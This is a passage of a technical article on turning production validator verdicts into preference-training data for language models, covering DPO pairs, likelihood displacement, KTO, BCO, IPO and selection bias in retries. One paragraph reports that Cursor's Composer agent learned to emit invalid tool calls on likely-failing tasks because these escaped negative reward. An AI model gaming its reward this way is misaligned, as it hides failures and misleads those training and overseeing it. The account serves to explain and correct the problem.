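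Requiring identical histories therefore excludes a lot of data. He et al. tried training only on steps with matching histories and report that it failed. Fan and Liu (2026) kept strict matching in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* and found no usable comparison for 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of steps in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Either no other step had the same history, or all the matching steps had the same outcome. Their method fills the gaps with estimates of progress, which DPO cannot use directly.

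Some methods match steps on more than the page alone but less than everything. *A^2Agent* (2026) groups steps by the actions that came before them. It leaves the current action out of the key because otherwise every step in a group would have the same action, leaving nothing to compare. *TRCA* (2026) matches on structural fields, such as page type and selected options, instead of exact text. For the refund assistant, a sensible key would include the order's contents, earlier refunds and any notes already read, but not the time of day or session number. Once two steps match, the shop still has to put both actions after one prompt and check that each makes sense there.

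#### Too many pairs from one state

Verma's code pairs every passing action in a group with every failing one. A page with one pass and one failure gives one pair, a page with five passes and three failures gives 15, and a page with 40 passes and 25 failures gives 1,000. If these were the only three pages, the busiest would supply 98% of the pairs, and the other two would have little effect on training. The 1,000 pairs would also contain only 65 logged actions, many of them probably identical, so training would repeat much the same comparison hundreds of times.

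### New samples for logged inputs

The most dependable way to get a second response is to sample the model again. The shop can take an email from the log, have the current assistant write several refund orders for it, and run them through the gate offline, with the payment system disconnected. All the orders then have the same input, model version and gate version.

Guo and colleagues did this for Q-Reflector. Each of their 880 inputs was a phone-agent action with screenshots from before and after, and the model had to decide whether the action was valid. They sampled five responses per input at temperature 0.8 and compared each verdict with a human-checked label. Complete responses in the required format could become chosen examples if the verdict was right, or rejected examples if it was wrong. After removing duplicates, they kept at most two rejected responses per input and paired each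 with a correct one.

This gave 559 pairs. With a limit of two per input, they must have come from between 280 and 559 of the 880 inputs (roughly a third to two-thirds). On the remaining inputs, the samples may all have been right or all wrong, or the labels may have been in dispute. The model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 78.4% to 82.2% over its last two training stages, reinforcement learning followed by DPO, so we can't attribute all of the gain to the pairs. The pairs were also selected only on the final verdict, so a chosen response could reach the right answer for a bad reason. The shop would have the same problem if its rules checked the refund amount but not the explanation.

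The shop can estimate its own yield before it generates anything. If every sampled order had an 80% chance of passing, five samples would include at least one pass and one block with probability

$$1 - 0.8^5 - 0.2^5 \approx 0.67$$

or about 6,700 of the 10,000 emails. The real figure would be lower, because the assistant handles some emails correctly every time and fails on others every time. Fifty thousand generations is also a real cost, and a human approver could not review that many extra orders. Offline sampling suits validators, rules and model judges much better.

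Sampling new actions from an agent requires a way to return it to the same point in a task. *Davinci-Tool* describes a 30-billion-parameter model for using software tools, trained in artificial environments that its developers could save and restore. The model first completed a task by taking its most likely action at each step. The developers saved up to ten decision points, restored each one, sampled two alternative actions and let the model continue from each to the end. Each scenario needed up to 21 complete runs, counting the original and two alternatives at each of ten points. A program then checked whether each run had met all the task's requirements. If one action led to success and another to failure, they became a pair, with at most one pair per decision point.

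This produced 1,150 pairs from 1,049 distinct histories, with chosen and rejected responses of almost equal length, about 68 and 70 tokens. DPO on these pairs raised the model's scores by 3.1, 2.2 and 3.4 points on three tests of tool use, but results on one category of task fell by 1.5 points. The gains are modest compared with those from supervised fine-tuning on 30,395 demonstrations, but the preference dataset was also much smaller.

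This method judges an action by how the run ends, so it would reject an action that looks fine but doesn't lead to a successful result. Verma's guardrail would pass that action because it judges the action itself. Since each action gets only one continuation here, a later mistake can turn a good action into the rejected response. Few production systems can be rewound in this way. A shop would need a copy of its order system in which the assistant could issue the same refund several times without paying anyone.

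### Pairs from different inputs

Pairing any passed order with any blocked one would give the shop 16 million possible pairs (8,000 × 2,000). Standard DPO software expects a single prompt per pair, so one of the two responses would follow the wrong email. The assistant is already extremely unlikely to answer an email about a kettle with a laptop refund, so making that answer less likely teaches it nothing about laptops.

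Custom software could score each response after its own email, but then the $\log Z$ terms distort the comparison. For example, suppose β is 1 and each email has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The reference model gives the good answer 95% of the time on an easy email and 20% of the time on a hard one. From the solution given earlier, $\log Z$ is about 0.97 for the easy email and 0.30 for the hard one. Subtracting $\log Z$ from an answer's reward gives that answer's log-ratio under the best possible model.

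| Pair | True reward gap | Gap in log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad answers to the same email | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good answer to the easy email, bad answer to the hard one | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Good answer to the hard email, bad answer to the easy one | 1.00 | 1.67 |

The quality gap is the same in every row, but DPO would treat the second row as a weak preference and the third as a strong one. The good answer to the easy email already has a probability of 95%, so it can barely rise. Random pairs from a real log would mostly resemble the second row, because easy emails tend to produce passes and hard emails tend to produce blocks. The assistant could also reduce the loss by learning what easy emails have in common, such as cheap products and short replies. When a blocked order has no passed order from the same email to pair with, a method that trains on single verdicts is a better choice.

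### When the chosen response becomes less likely

As the kettle example showed, DPO can widen the gap between two responses while making both less likely. This is a particular risk when the responses are very similar, as they often are with human corrections and retries that change a single field.

The reason is that both responses use the same model weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. One small step of ordinary gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the log-probabilities by approximately

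$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta k\,\bigl(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\bigr)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta k\,\bigl(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k$ is a positive factor from the loss. The term $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far a change that helps one response also helps the other. If it exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, pushing the rejected response down lowers the chosen one by more than the direct push raises it.

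Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6. In units of $\eta k$, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and that of the rejected response by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The gap between them grows by 1.8, so the loss falls, but both responses become less likely. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which for the kettle email might include replies offering a £50 refund or no refund.

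*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) traces this effect, now called likelihood displacement, to several papers from 2024. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) summarises one of them, in which Pal and colleagues found that DPO could lose accuracy when the two responses differed by only a few edits. Their method, Smaug, adds a term to the loss to keep the likelihood high. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) showed that probability could move from the chosen response to responses with the opposite meaning, and that training intended to make a model refuse unsafe prompts could leave it less safe.

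Later work supports the finding. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a theorem under which the chosen response's probability can fall when the two responses are similar. In one of its training runs, that probability rose slowly, then declined, so a check in the first few hundred steps could miss the decline. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes how the probabilities of both responses tend to approach zero, and proposes a different penalty for moving away from the reference model.

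Another cause besides similarity, according to Mouiche and Bahi (2026) in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, is continued pressure on rejected responses that are already very unlikely. They trained a 410-million-parameter model on 5,000 pairs of ordinary chat responses. Under plain DPO, the chosen responses' log-probability fell by 11.9, which makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. Their method weakens the pressure on a rejected response once its probability is low. They call this a gate, but it is unrelated to the gates that check production outputs.

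| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Longer supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift (weaker push on all rejected responses) | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO (a different preference loss) | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO (rewards held near fixed targets) | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
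| Gradient-Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

All figures are changes in log-probability. The two methods with the widest gaps also did much of the worst damage to other responses, so the gap alone is a poor measure of success. These results come from one small model, although Mouiche and Bahi found similar benefits from their method on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Another remedy is to add a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, gave this term a weight of 0.2 and considered it crucial to performance. They also left end-of-response tokens out of the loss, because training would otherwise both raise and lower the probability of a token that the two responses share. Risky pairs can also be removed. *Unintentional Unalignment* ranks pairs by how similar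 the two responses are in the model's internal representations, and dropping the most similar pairs prevented the loss of safety. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* reports that such filtering can be more effective than the extra loss term.

Some close pairs are worth keeping because they isolate the error. A £45 draft and its £40 correction differ only in the amount, but if two orders also differ in wording, length and tone, the pair doesn't identify which difference mattered. *DCRM* (2025) scores pairs on this basis, favouring those with a large difference in quality and few other differences. It measures the other differences by edit distance and by the gap in log-probability under the reference model.

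The shop can reasonably keep its close pairs if it plots the log-probability of the chosen responses throughout training, on both training and held-out pairs. If the log-probability falls steadily, which the training loss would not reveal, the shop can add the likelihood term, remove the most similar pairs or stop training earlier.

### Older logs and on-policy samples

A log from the past year contains outputs from several versions of the assistant. DPO can train on them, since its loss is defined for any two responses to the same input, whatever their source. The Instella-MoE pairs described earlier, for example, came from two other models. Old outputs may still not be the best use of training time.

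Suppose an old version of the assistant often added a zero to refunds and the current version never does. A pair with a £400 refund as the rejected response would then correct a mistake that no longer happens. It could also do harm by pushing down the probability of a response that is already very unlikely, which Mouiche and Bahi warn about. One of their measures, the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response, would make a useful filter. They start to weaken the push when this mean falls to around 0.10. A 20-token refund order with a log-probability of −11 has a mean of about 0.58, so the model might well make that mistake. At −60 the mean is about 0.05, and the shop could leave the pair out. The right cut-off will vary with the model and the task.

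To build TeleChat's preference pairs, Wang and colleagues took every rejected response from their own models, so that training would correct errors those models actually made. Chosen responses could come from other models, but the researchers preferred their own when scores tied for the highest. The chosen response had to score at least 8 out of 10 and at least 2 points more than the rejected one, because model judges are too erratic for small differences to mean much. After each of three rounds of training, they generated new pairs from the latest model. They don't report the separate benefit of any of these choices.

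Using fresh samples also avoids pairing outputs that were judged by gate versions with different standards. If the shop uses logged outputs instead, it should rerun them through the current gate and pair them by the new verdicts.

Logs still contain things that sampling can't reproduce, such as real customer emails, reviewers' corrections and records of which refunds customers later disputed. The shop would do best to build most of its data by taking emails from the log and generating new orders with the current assistant. It can then add human corrections and rebuilt retries, as long as the rejected response is still reasonably likely under the current model.

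### Rules for the final dataset

The shop should remove duplicates before it forms pairs. Order numbers, timestamps and session codes can make identical outputs look different, so the comparison should ignore them. *Davinci-Tool* similarly standardises actions to remove differences caused by temporary identifiers. Customers using the same complaint template may also send hundreds of emails that differ only in the name and order number. A pair with identical chosen and rejected responses has no effect on training, because the two halves of the gradient cancel. Such a pair usually means that the gate gave the same output different verdicts, so someone should find out why. Someone should also investigate any two pairs that rank the same responses in opposite orders.

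The shop should check response lengths across the whole dataset. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and if the chosen responses are usually longer, the model can fit many pairs by learning to write more. Retries may be longer because they explain the correction, and human edits may be shorter because reviewers are busy. The shop can compare the length differences within each source of pairs, then drop or resample pairs until the average difference is close to zero. It should make an exception where length is part of the error, such as when a blocked order lacks a required field. *Explicit Preference Optimization* mentions a version of DPO that penalizes length differences, which is an option when there are too few pairs to discard any.

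A cap on pairs per input stops a few cases from dominating. Guo and colleagues allowed two, Wang and colleagues four, and *Davinci-Tool* one per decision point. With a cap of four, the three pages in the earlier example would supply one, four and four pairs instead of one, 15 and 1,000. The shop should choose which pairs to keep at random from distinct responses. It should apply the cap across all sources combined, since one email could have a retry, a human correction and several fresh samples.

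Finally, the shop should divide its data into training and validation sets before it builds pairs. If it builds the pairs first and splits them at random, the same £40 refund could be the chosen response in both sets, and the validation score would partly measure memorization. Splitting by email is better but may not be enough, because a customer can write three times about one cracked kettle. Assigning each customer to one set, with all their emails, retries and corrections, prevents this overlap. For agents, every run of a task should stay in the same set. Guo and colleagues held out 71 individual actions from the same sources as their training data, so steps from a single task could fall on both sides of their validation split. They avoided the problem in their main results by testing on separate benchmarks.

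## Training on verdicts that have no counterpart

Most verdicts in the shop's log have no counterpart. Even if the 600 passed retries and 150 human corrections all came from different emails, they would match only 750 of the 2,000 blocked orders and none of the 8,000 passed ones. Several methods can train on the unmatched outputs one at a time.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on passed outputs only. It raises the probability of each of the 8,000 passed orders and ignores the 2,000 blocked ones. Most passed orders are ones the assistant already writes, so training on them changes it little. A mistake like the £400 kettle refund becomes less likely only if training on the passed orders happens to shift probability away from it.

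### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which also uses the blocked outputs. Its name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\bigr]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[c(x,y) - z_0]\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ passed} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[z_0 - c(x,y)]\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ was blocked} \end{cases}$$

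Here $c$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ if $y$ is desirable and $\lambda_U$ if it is undesirable. The reference point $z_0$ takes the place of the second response. In theory it is the model's current divergence from the reference model, but measuring that requires sampling from the model, which is slow, so KTO estimates it. KTO matches each input in a batch with the output for a different input, such as the kettle email with a laptop refund, then averages the log-ratios of these mismatches and replaces a negative average with zero. If training makes every refund order more likely regardless of the email, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves.

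In the kettle example, with β = 0.1, $z_0$ = 0, $\lambda_D$ = 1 and $\lambda_U$ = 4, the £40 refund's log-ratio of +1.0 has reduced its loss from 0.5 to 0.475. The £400 refund's log-ratio of −3.0 has reduced its loss from 2.0 to 1.70. Neither calculation needs the other output.

With equal weights, the shop's passed orders would have four times the total influence of its blocked ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable outputs. With 8,000 passes, 2,000 blocks and $\lambda_D$ = 1, $\lambda_U$ would be between 2.67 and 4. They found this range by experiment and suggest giving undesirable outputs more weight when avoiding harm matters most. A shop that loses a lot of money on wrong refunds might therefore go above 4.

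In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter model with only one response per input. It beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO on the full set of pairs. The margins of error were nearly 4 points each, so it is safer to say that KTO matched DPO with 72% less data. In a test on another model, KTO did at least as well as DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

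The shop has the opposite imbalance, which may be easier to handle. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that removing desirable examples hurt KTO much more than removing undesirable ones. That result comes from diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right. A bigger concern is that these tests started from preference data, where the good and bad responses answer the same kinds of input, while blocked outputs in a production log tend to come from harder inputs.

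### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, designed a method for that problem. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) trains the model to score passed outputs above a threshold and blocked outputs below it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pass}}\log\sigma\bigl(\beta c(x,y) - \delta\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{block}}\Bigl[w(x)\log\sigma\bigl(\delta - \beta c(x,y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

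The threshold $\delta$ is halfway between the average $\beta c$ for passed outputs and the average for blocked outputs, smoothed over batches. The weight $w(x)$ corrects for differences between the two sets of inputs. Because the formula averages each class separately, 8,000 passes and 2,000 blocks start with equal total influence. Training code that averages over a mixed batch would give the passes more influence.

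The connection to DPO comes from multiplying out the two classification losses. For a passed and a blocked output with the same input, let $a$ and $b$ be their values of $\beta c - \delta$. Leaving out $w$, the BCO loss is the logarithm of

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b}) = 1 + e^{-(a-b)} + e^{-a} + e^{b}$$

The first two terms on the right alone would give the DPO loss. The other two are always positive, so the BCO loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, and setting $\delta$ to the midpoint minimizes the excess. For the kettle outputs, the BCO loss is 1.196 and the DPO loss is 0.513, so the bound is loose at this stage, but it tightens as training separates the scores.

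To find $w(x)$, Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to predict the verdict from the input alone, then use the predicted odds of a pass. Their derivation assumes equal numbers of passes and blocks. With four passes per block, the shop should divide the odds by four. Suppose its log contains two kinds of email:

| Kind of email | Passed | Blocked | Odds of a pass | Weight per blocked order | Weighted blocked total |
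|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 5,700 | 300 | 19.0 | 4.75 | 1,425 |
| Partial refund | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1.35 | 0.34 | 575 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | | | 2,000 |

After weighting, full refunds account for 71% of both classes. Without the division by four, blocked orders would have four times their intended influence. But even the correct weights also reduce the influence of blocked partial refunds, where the assistant fails most often. The alternative is to weight the passed orders to match the blocked ones. Jung and colleagues tried this, and it did best in one of three comparisons but worse than no weighting in another.

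An unbalanced log can also skew the threshold $\delta$. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, warn that $\delta$ drifts towards the larger class if it comes from a joint average over each batch. If passed orders averaged +1 and blocked ones −1, the midpoint would be 0, but a pooled average over the shop's log would be 0.6. They instead keep a separate running average for each class and set $\delta$ to the midpoint of the two.

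Jung and colleagues tested BCO on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, counting only the top helpfulness score as a thumbs-up. Input weighting raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-3.5 from 13.8% to 16.2%. KTO failed to improve the same model on two of the three datasets, possibly in part because Jung and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 0.000001. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at five times that rate.

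The two methods also respond differently to surprising verdicts. Suppose the gate let one £400 refund through but blocked many similar ones, and training has pushed that refund's score to 5 below the threshold. KTO's upward push on the score would be under 3% of its maximum, while BCO's would be about 99%. Some false passes therefore have little effect on KTO training, but the same can happen with correct outputs that are hard to learn.

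Neither method cancels the $\log Z$ term, because both compare outputs from different inputs against a shared threshold. But they require less of the data than cross-email pairs do. If every good output has reward 1 and every bad one has reward 0, the best model never lowers a good output's probability or raises a bad one's. A threshold of zero on the log-ratio then separates good from bad on every email, even though the gaps differ.

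### What blocked outputs add

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, November 2026) measured how much worse a model performs when training discards failures. The model has 0.6 billion parameters, and it reads a message and gives a probability to each option on a list. Bandit feedback means that the log records the outcome only for the option the system picked.

The main log contained customers' messages to a bank, with ten options for each. Yuan's method, Chosen-Action Proper Scoring (CAPS), minimises $(r - p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the picked option and $r$ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. This raises $p$ when the pick was right and lowers it when the pick was wrong. The comparison method trained only on the right picks. In a second log, the model had to identify the emotion in a message from six options.

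| Training on 5,000 logged picks | Accuracy, bank messages | Accuracy, emotions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Right picks only | 90.5% | 61.5% |
| CAPS, right and wrong picks | 93.1% | 82.7% |
| Correct answer for every message | 94.6% | 87.1% |

The bank result is closer to the shop's situation, because about 74% of the logged picks were right, compared with 47% for emotions. With only 500 bank messages, the two methods tied. Training on right picks alone also made the model overconfident. When each model answered only the bank messages on which it was at least 95% confident, this one got 5.8% of them wrong, compared with 1.4% for CAPS. However, CAPS answered only 74% of the messages, while the model trained on right picks alone answered 92%.

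Yuan simulated the feedback from existing labels, so the logs lacked the delays and selective reporting of real use. Yuan also did not test KTO. The CAPS figures average three training runs with different random seeds, but the figures for right picks alone come from a single run. The bank task included an "other" option that was never correct, and only CAPS could learn this directly from the failures. More importantly for the shop, a wrong pick leaves only nine possible answers, while a blocked refund order leaves countless alternatives. A model probably learns less from blocked text than these results suggest.

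### DRIFT

Some logs contain many clear failures and few clear successes. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used real users' conversations with ChatGPT that a GPT-4-based method had labelled for satisfaction. About 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction.

DRIFT starts with a round of DPO on 491 cases in which a revised reply satisfied a previously dissatisfied user. It then keeps each unsatisfactory reply as the rejected response and has the current model generate the chosen one from a prompt that includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. After one pass of DPO, the updated model generates new chosen responses for the next round.

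The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. SPIN, one of the comparison methods, does the reverse and pairs real satisfactory replies with model-generated rejected responses. Iterative DPO generates both the preferred and the rejected responses. WildBench uses difficult requests from real users, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's.

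| Method, after two rounds | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 wins | Wins adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| First 491 pairs only | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| SPIN, about 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Iterative DPO, about 4,000 examples | 48.9 | 41.2% | 40.1% |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 examples | 51.1 | 43.8% | 41.5% |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 examples | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

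DRIFT beat both alternatives, but most of the length-adjusted gain came from the first 491 pairs. WildBench also takes its requests from the same collection of conversations as the training data. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on all the examples fell from 48.6% to 45.3% in the second round.

DRIFT does not check that the new reply is better than the old one. For the kettle email, the assistant might write another £400 refund, which would become the chosen response. The shop can avoid this by running each new order through its gate and keeping only those that pass.

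### Cursor Tab

Cursor, an AI code editor, learns from single verdicts without building pairs. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer can press Tab to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from September 2025, explain the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

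$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The reward used in practice also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the reduction came from suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they compared the two models.

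This is reinforcement learning because training directly increases the average reward of the model's own actions. It uses the policy gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the model's action and $R$ is the reward. Each example needs only one action and its reward, while a preference pair would need a second suggestion for the same code. A pair also couldn't express the 25% threshold, because it records only which response is better.

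The average has to be over actions from the current model, so older logs are unsuitable. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect data from it, while Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The shop could use the same idea with rewards of 0.2 for a pass, −0.8 for a block and 0 for handing the email to a person. These rewards would favour writing an order only when a pass is at least 80% likely. But 10,000 runs are far too few for frequent updates of this kind.

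Cursor later applied the approach to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor had left invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. The shop should likewise count a malformed refund order as a block, while still excluding crashes that the assistant didn't cause.

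### When to use each method

If the gate can run offline, the shop should gather fresh samples first. By the earlier estimate, this could give DPO pairs for up to about two-thirds of the emails. If the gate blocks every sample for an email, a human correction is the best source of a chosen response.

If a person has to judge each output, or the original situation can't be recreated, the shop should look in the log for retries and corrections. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better when pairs contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to work better otherwise. If its reviewers are unreliable, the shop could split each pair into two single examples and use KTO.

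When most blocked outputs still have no counterpart, training on single verdicts is the better choice. The shop could start with KTO and a $\lambda_U$ of about 4, adding its 750 pairs as 1,500 single examples. BCO is worth trying if a classifier can predict the verdict well from the email alone, since that means the passed and blocked emails differ. Fine-tuning on passed orders takes little effort and gives a baseline for both methods. It may be enough if the log has only a few hundred runs or hardly any blocks. Published comparisons of these methods mostly use simulated verdicts, so the shop should compare the methods on its own held-out emails before choosing one.

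## How gate data differ from human preference labels

In the training file, a pair built from gate verdicts looks the same as a pair labelled by a person, and DPO treats them the same way. But they differ in three ways, each of which needs its own remedy: a gate checks different things than a person does, its verdicts look more certain than they should, and a production log yields pairs for only some of its inputs.

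### What each judgment covers

A gate checks only the criteria built into it, so a rude refund reason can pass as easily as a polite one. A person comparing two refund orders can react to anything they notice, including problems nobody thought to write a rule for.

A verdict can also depend more on the harm a mistake would do than on the quality of the output. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, describe a system at a Chinese logistics company that recommends whether to approve or reject appeals about damaged parcels. According to a comment in the source code, its developers preferred rejecting too many appeals to rejecting too few, because staff can reconsider a rejection but cannot undo an approval. That policy is sensible for a gate, but if the shop's gate followed it, many blocked orders would be good, and training would make the assistant less likely to produce orders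 like them.

Verdicts also don't rank outputs that received the same verdict. If the assistant writes five refund orders for one email and the gate passes four, a person could compare all ten pairs, but the verdicts rank only the four pairs that include the rejected order.

Finally, the log contains only emails that customers sent and orders that the assistant wrote. If nobody has yet asked for a refund in dollars, the log has no example of such a request. People who collect preference labels can write such an email themselves and compare answers from several models. But the log reflects the shop's real work, including mistakes that a labelling team might never have imagined.

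### Certain verdicts and unbounded rewards

If a validator always passes well-formed orders and blocks malformed ones, the difference in their rewards under the Bradley-Terry model must satisfy σ(difference) = 1, which no finite number does. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best model under the DPO objective therefore gives the malformed order a probability of exactly zero, whatever the value of β. This explains the overfitting that Xia and colleagues warn about.

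Human labels have the same problem in a milder form. If 80% of people prefer one response, the reward difference is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every preference look certain. Even with three labels per pair, all three people would choose the favourite 51% of the time (0.8³). Collecting more human labels would eventually show that some people prefer the other response, whereas a deterministic gate returns the same result however often it runs.

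Reinforcement learning from human feedback is less exposed because its separate reward model never reaches infinite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. Stopping training early helps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also propose a different objective, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which maximises the probability that the model's response beats one from a comparison model, minus $\tau$ times the divergence from the reference model. The constant $\tau$ plays the same role as β in DPO. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the optimal gap between two log-ratios cannot exceed $1/\tau$.

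For training on pairs, the objective becomes a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad h = c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)$$

The target is $1/(2\tau)$ because each pair enters the calculation in both orders. One order pulls $h$ towards $1/\tau$ and the other towards zero, so the best value is halfway between them.

In the kettle example, the gap $h$ had reached 4.0. With β and τ both set to 0.1, the IPO target is 5:

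| Gap $h$ | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 2,025 |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, although more and more slowly. The IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 5 and rises beyond that, so training pushes larger gaps back toward 5.

The choice of τ matters because the target is measured from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a small target may not reverse a wrong ranking. The reference model gave the wrong refund, £400, a log-probability 1.0 higher than the right one. With τ = 1, the target is only 0.5, so the wrong refund would still be more likely when the loss reached zero. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, which is enough to reverse the order.

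IPO also doesn't stop both responses from becoming less likely, because it controls the ratio between them and not how far each one moves from the reference model (*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, 2023). The drop in likelihood was small in Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, though.

A limit is useful to the shop even though a malformed order should have a probability near zero, because each rejected response contains much more than its error. The £400 order also has the right order number and a reasonable explanation, and DPO lowers the probability of the whole text. Some verdicts are also wrong. IPO limits how far any one pair can move the model, but it doesn't correct the verdict.

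### How retries select their inputs

Suppose the assistant makes up to three independent attempts at each email and stops when the gate passes one. The shop builds a pair whenever a blocked first attempt leads to a later pass. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, an email yields a pair with probability

$$(1-p)\bigl[1-(1-p)^2\bigr]$$

This example uses made-up traffic of 10,000 emails, with an overall pass rate above the shop's 80% so that the three kinds of email are easier to tell apart. The counts are rounded expected values.

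| Kind of email | Emails | Pass probability | First attempt blocked | Pairs | Share of pairs | No pass in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 0.95 | 450 | 449 | 58.5% | 1 |
| Medium | 800 | 0.50 | 400 | 300 | 39.1% | 100 |
| Hard | 200 | 0.05 | 190 | 19 | 2.4% | 171 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,040 | 767 | 100% | 273 |

Medium emails make up 8% of the traffic and 39.1% of the pairs. Hard emails make up 2% of the traffic and 18% of the blocked first attempts, but only 2.4% of the pairs. Most hard emails never produce a pass, so the assistant gets almost no training on the emails where it most needs help. An email is most likely to yield a pair when its pass probability is about 42%.

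Unlike gate data, human preference labels don't require a successful output. A person can choose the better of two bad refund orders, so even an email the assistant always gets wrong can produce a label. This may be the strongest reason to pay for some human comparisons on hard emails.

The mix of examples can change a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on subsets chosen by different automatic selection rules, with the same training budget. The models had similar task accuracy but differed sharply in how often they refused, how much they wrote and how readily they agreed with users. The researchers could predict the direction of each change from the kinds of example that a rule favoured. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the effect may differ for DPO.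 Their diagnostic is still easy to apply, as it only divides each kind's share of the selected data by its share of the whole. For the table above, this gives 0.65 for easy emails, 4.9 for medium ones and 1.2 for hard ones.

### Courts, lenders and medical tests

Statisticians have studied this kind of missing data for decades. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. A model trained on released defendants therefore learns about people judges considered safe enough to release.

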